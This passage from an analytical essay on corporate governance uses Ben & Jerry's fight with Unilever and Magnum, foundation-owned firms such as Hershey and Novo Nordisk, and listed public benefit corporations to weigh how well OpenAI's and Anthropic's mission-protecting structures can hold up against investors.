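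To win the deal, Unilever agreed to share authority with an independent board. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and chose the chief executive. The board received "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and the use of the trademark. Fried and Reiter describe an 11-seat board with nine seats for independent directors, who elected their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could request that one of them be removed.

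Unilever's chief counsel at the time thought the deal differed from other purchases of socially responsible businesses because it was permanent. "It isn’t like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, as quoted in Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The foundation is Ben & Jerry's charitable arm and a party to the lawsuit against Unilever, so its brief gives one side's account.

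For about twenty years the arrangement worked, or at least the disputes stayed private. The board says its objections saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that the chief executive had proposed closing in 2008. It also says it resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. These decisions cost Unilever money, though not much for a company of its size.

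### The boycott and the lawsuits

In July 2021 the board announced an end to sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so the brand would probably have had to leave Israel altogether. Fried and Reiter think the directors exceeded their powers, because the agreement tied them to the company's "historical" mission and its articles called that mission nonpartisan. The directors thought the decision was clearly within their responsibility.

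At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter put the fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion over a very short period, while Gioino puts it at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever also published disappointing results around the time of the announcement, so neither figure measures the cost of the boycott alone.

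After Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights in 2022, the directors sued. They settled that December on fairly good terms. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. But the two sides soon disagreed about which groups qualified. An arbitrator found in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably refused Mittal's first choices.

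The directors sued again that November. Over the following months they accused Unilever of blocking statements on Gaza and on Donald Trump and of ousting a chief executive who cooperated with them. Unilever denied censorship and said the executive had resigned voluntarily. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation after a dispute over an audit.

### How the owner removed the directors

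Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum kept Ben & Jerry's independent board but imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who remained had ties to the parent company.

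The former directors then had trouble establishing standing to sue. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes him as finding that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry’s." He acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board, which had primary responsibility for the company's mission.

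The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments, Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. If they win on the eligibility rules, the removals may turn out to have been unlawful.

Five days after the ruling, the company named three new independent directors found through an executive search firm. Their backgrounds suggest they could act independently. Ben & Jerry's (2026) describes careers in civil rights, free speech, and economic and environmental justice, and one of them, Nora Benavidez, worked on a First Amendment lawsuit over government retaliation against journalists. But the merger agreement had let independent directors choose their own successors, and none of the previous ones remained on the board to do so. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026) that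 the company had added the new directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the agreement. The company also plans to replace its foundation.

Much of the activism has survived. In September 2026 a spokesperson told Food Processing that the company had recently taken positions on immigration enforcement and voting rights and had criticized the Trump administration over mail-in ballots (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026). It was also selling an "anti-authoritarianism flavor". Cohen says the brand has nonetheless shied away from criticism when it mattered most. An owner can easily tolerate politics that its customers like, so the current campaigns are little evidence of what would happen if the new directors wanted something expensive.

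Fried and Reiter see the episode mainly as a failure of guardians who had too much freedom. *Social Mission Impossible*, published in early 2024 before the funding cut and the removals, blamed an unchecked parent company. Those later events fit its explanation better. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the removals could show that the owner had power over the directors all along, but they answer that the legality of the removals is still disputed, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as though the directors could not be dismissed.

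Ben & Jerry's independent directors held their powers by agreement with an owner that had all the stock, and the owner weakened them through the bylaws. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are somewhat safer on that point because each holds its own special share. As a large shareholder, the Foundation also has the right to sue over the mission, while Anthropic's trust could presumably go to court only to defend the voting rights of its share.

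### Companies that foundations own

Foundations control some large and successful businesses, especially in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of the drug company Novo Nordisk, and the brewer Carlsberg has a similar owner. The German engineering company Bosch has a similar structure, but Fried and Reiter set it aside because it has no outside investors whose interests could conflict with the mission. The best-known American example is the chocolate company Hershey, where a charitable trust holds roughly 80% of the votes and uses its income from the company to support a school.

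These foundations are very hard to dislodge. A hostile bidder cannot buy Hershey without the trustees' votes, and the trust still controls the company decades after Milton Hershey's death. Fried and Reiter write that the Danish foundation's control makes pressure from activist hedge funds almost impossible. Both companies have public shareholders, who bought stock knowing that they would not choose the board. So investors do not always end up in charge.

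But investors at these companies have little reason to fight for control, because the controlling body wants much the same thing they do. Fried and Reiter borrow a distinction from the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who separate companies that a nonprofit controls for income from those it controls to steer their conduct. The table applies that distinction to the two older companies and the two labs.

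| Controlling body | Power over the company's board | Purpose | Does it benefit when the company makes more money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey trust | Appoints every director | Supporting a school and its students | Yes |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Appoints a majority | A stable basis for the company, and support for research, hospitals and humanitarian causes | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints every director | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity | Yes, through its shares, but the mission may require giving up profit |
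| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects three of seven and shares control of a fourth | Anthropic's public benefit | No |

The Hershey trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Even there, the trust's interests don't align perfectly with investors', since directors tend to defer to whoever controls the trust. At Novo Nordisk, three of the foundation's four purposes depend on steady cash from the company, and keeping control of the board is probably enough to achieve the fourth. Directors may also be liable under Danish law if they deliberately or negligently cause the company a loss. OpenAI Group's directors, by contrast, must ignore investors' interests on safety and security.

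Fried and Reiter conclude that Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure OpenAI's investors. Their argument should also worry the public, for the opposite reason. The two companies show that a foundation can keep the right to choose directors for a very long time, but they are poor evidence that it would use that right to stop a profitable product, because their foundations' purposes rarely call for it.

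OpenAI's Foundation has features of both types. Its safety committee exists to steer the company, while its grants depend on the company's value. If grant-making came to dominate, the Foundation might become as durable as the Danish ones because investors would have nothing to object to. Anthropic's trust lacks that source of stability because it has no income from the company to protect. This makes its trustees more disinterested and gives investors more reason to resent them.

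### Listed public benefit corporations

Few PBCs have traded on a stock exchange. La Nación names the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than the AI labs. Veeva went public in 2013 as an ordinary company and became a PBC in 2021. Shareholders must approve such a conversion, so public investors will evidently accept the form when they do not expect it to cost them much.

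Their acceptance is little evidence of whether PBC status changes how a company behaves. Companies choose the form, and those that already treat customers and staff well may be more likely to choose it. A fair comparison would follow similar companies before and after some of them converted, and look at what they did when public benefit and profit conflicted. Reports alone would not be enough, because a Delaware PBC's board picks the standards for judging the company's progress. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told La Nación that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

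A stock market listing may help outsiders a little in other ways. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis expects a public Anthropic to disclose more about itself, partly because securities law requires it and partly because investors will keep asking. Google's example is a reason for caution. Its 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil," which had no legal force there, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

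MPower Financing, the student lender whose directors won the *Drakes Landing* case, was a PBC that had run out of money. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), the funds that rescued it agreed to lend about $28 million and received the right to appoint a majority of the board and to veto a range of company decisions. The company held no shareholder vote on the deal.

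The legal freedom meant to protect a company's mission from investors also protected MPower's directors when they gave investors control. The funds that took control may still serve MPower's mission well, and the alternative may have been bankruptcy, which would have helped no students.

### Where the money comes from

Several of these outcomes depended on whether the company was paying out money or needed it from others. Hershey and Novo Nordisk pay cash to the bodies that control them. DeepMind needed Google to cover its losses, and MPower needed its lenders. Ben & Jerry's lost its independence in 2000 after years of poor results, before the guardians existed. xAI fits this pattern less well, since there is no sign that investors demanded the change.

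The labs have looked more like DeepMind than like Hershey. OpenAI gave up its profit cap while raising tens of billions of dollars, and Anthropic owes hundreds of billions for computing power over the coming years. Each time a lab needs another large round of funding, it has to ask investors, at least informally, for permission to keep its structure, which a foundation that lives on dividends seldom has to do.

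Anthropic has an answer to part of this, because the stock it sold to public investors cannot outvote the founders and some of its biggest backers hold non-voting stock. Hershey's trust also keeps control while outsiders own shares, but Hershey's directors owe their first duty to stockholders. Anthropic is asking investors to fund a company that might one day refuse to earn them money. No foundation-owned company described here has had to raise capital on Anthropic's scale while asking investors to accept that risk.

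If the labs became as profitable as Novo Nordisk, their structures could last for generations, which would strengthen the legitimacy objection. Self-appointed individuals run both the Hershey trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and they are insulated from the public as well as from investors. People can tolerate this in a chocolate company because they don't have to buy its products.

Danish company law gives one group outside the foundation, the company's employees, a formal say. They can elect half as many directors as the shareholders do, so if shareholders elect eight, employees can elect four more. A foundation cannot withdraw this right because it is set by law, but the right covers only people who work for the company.
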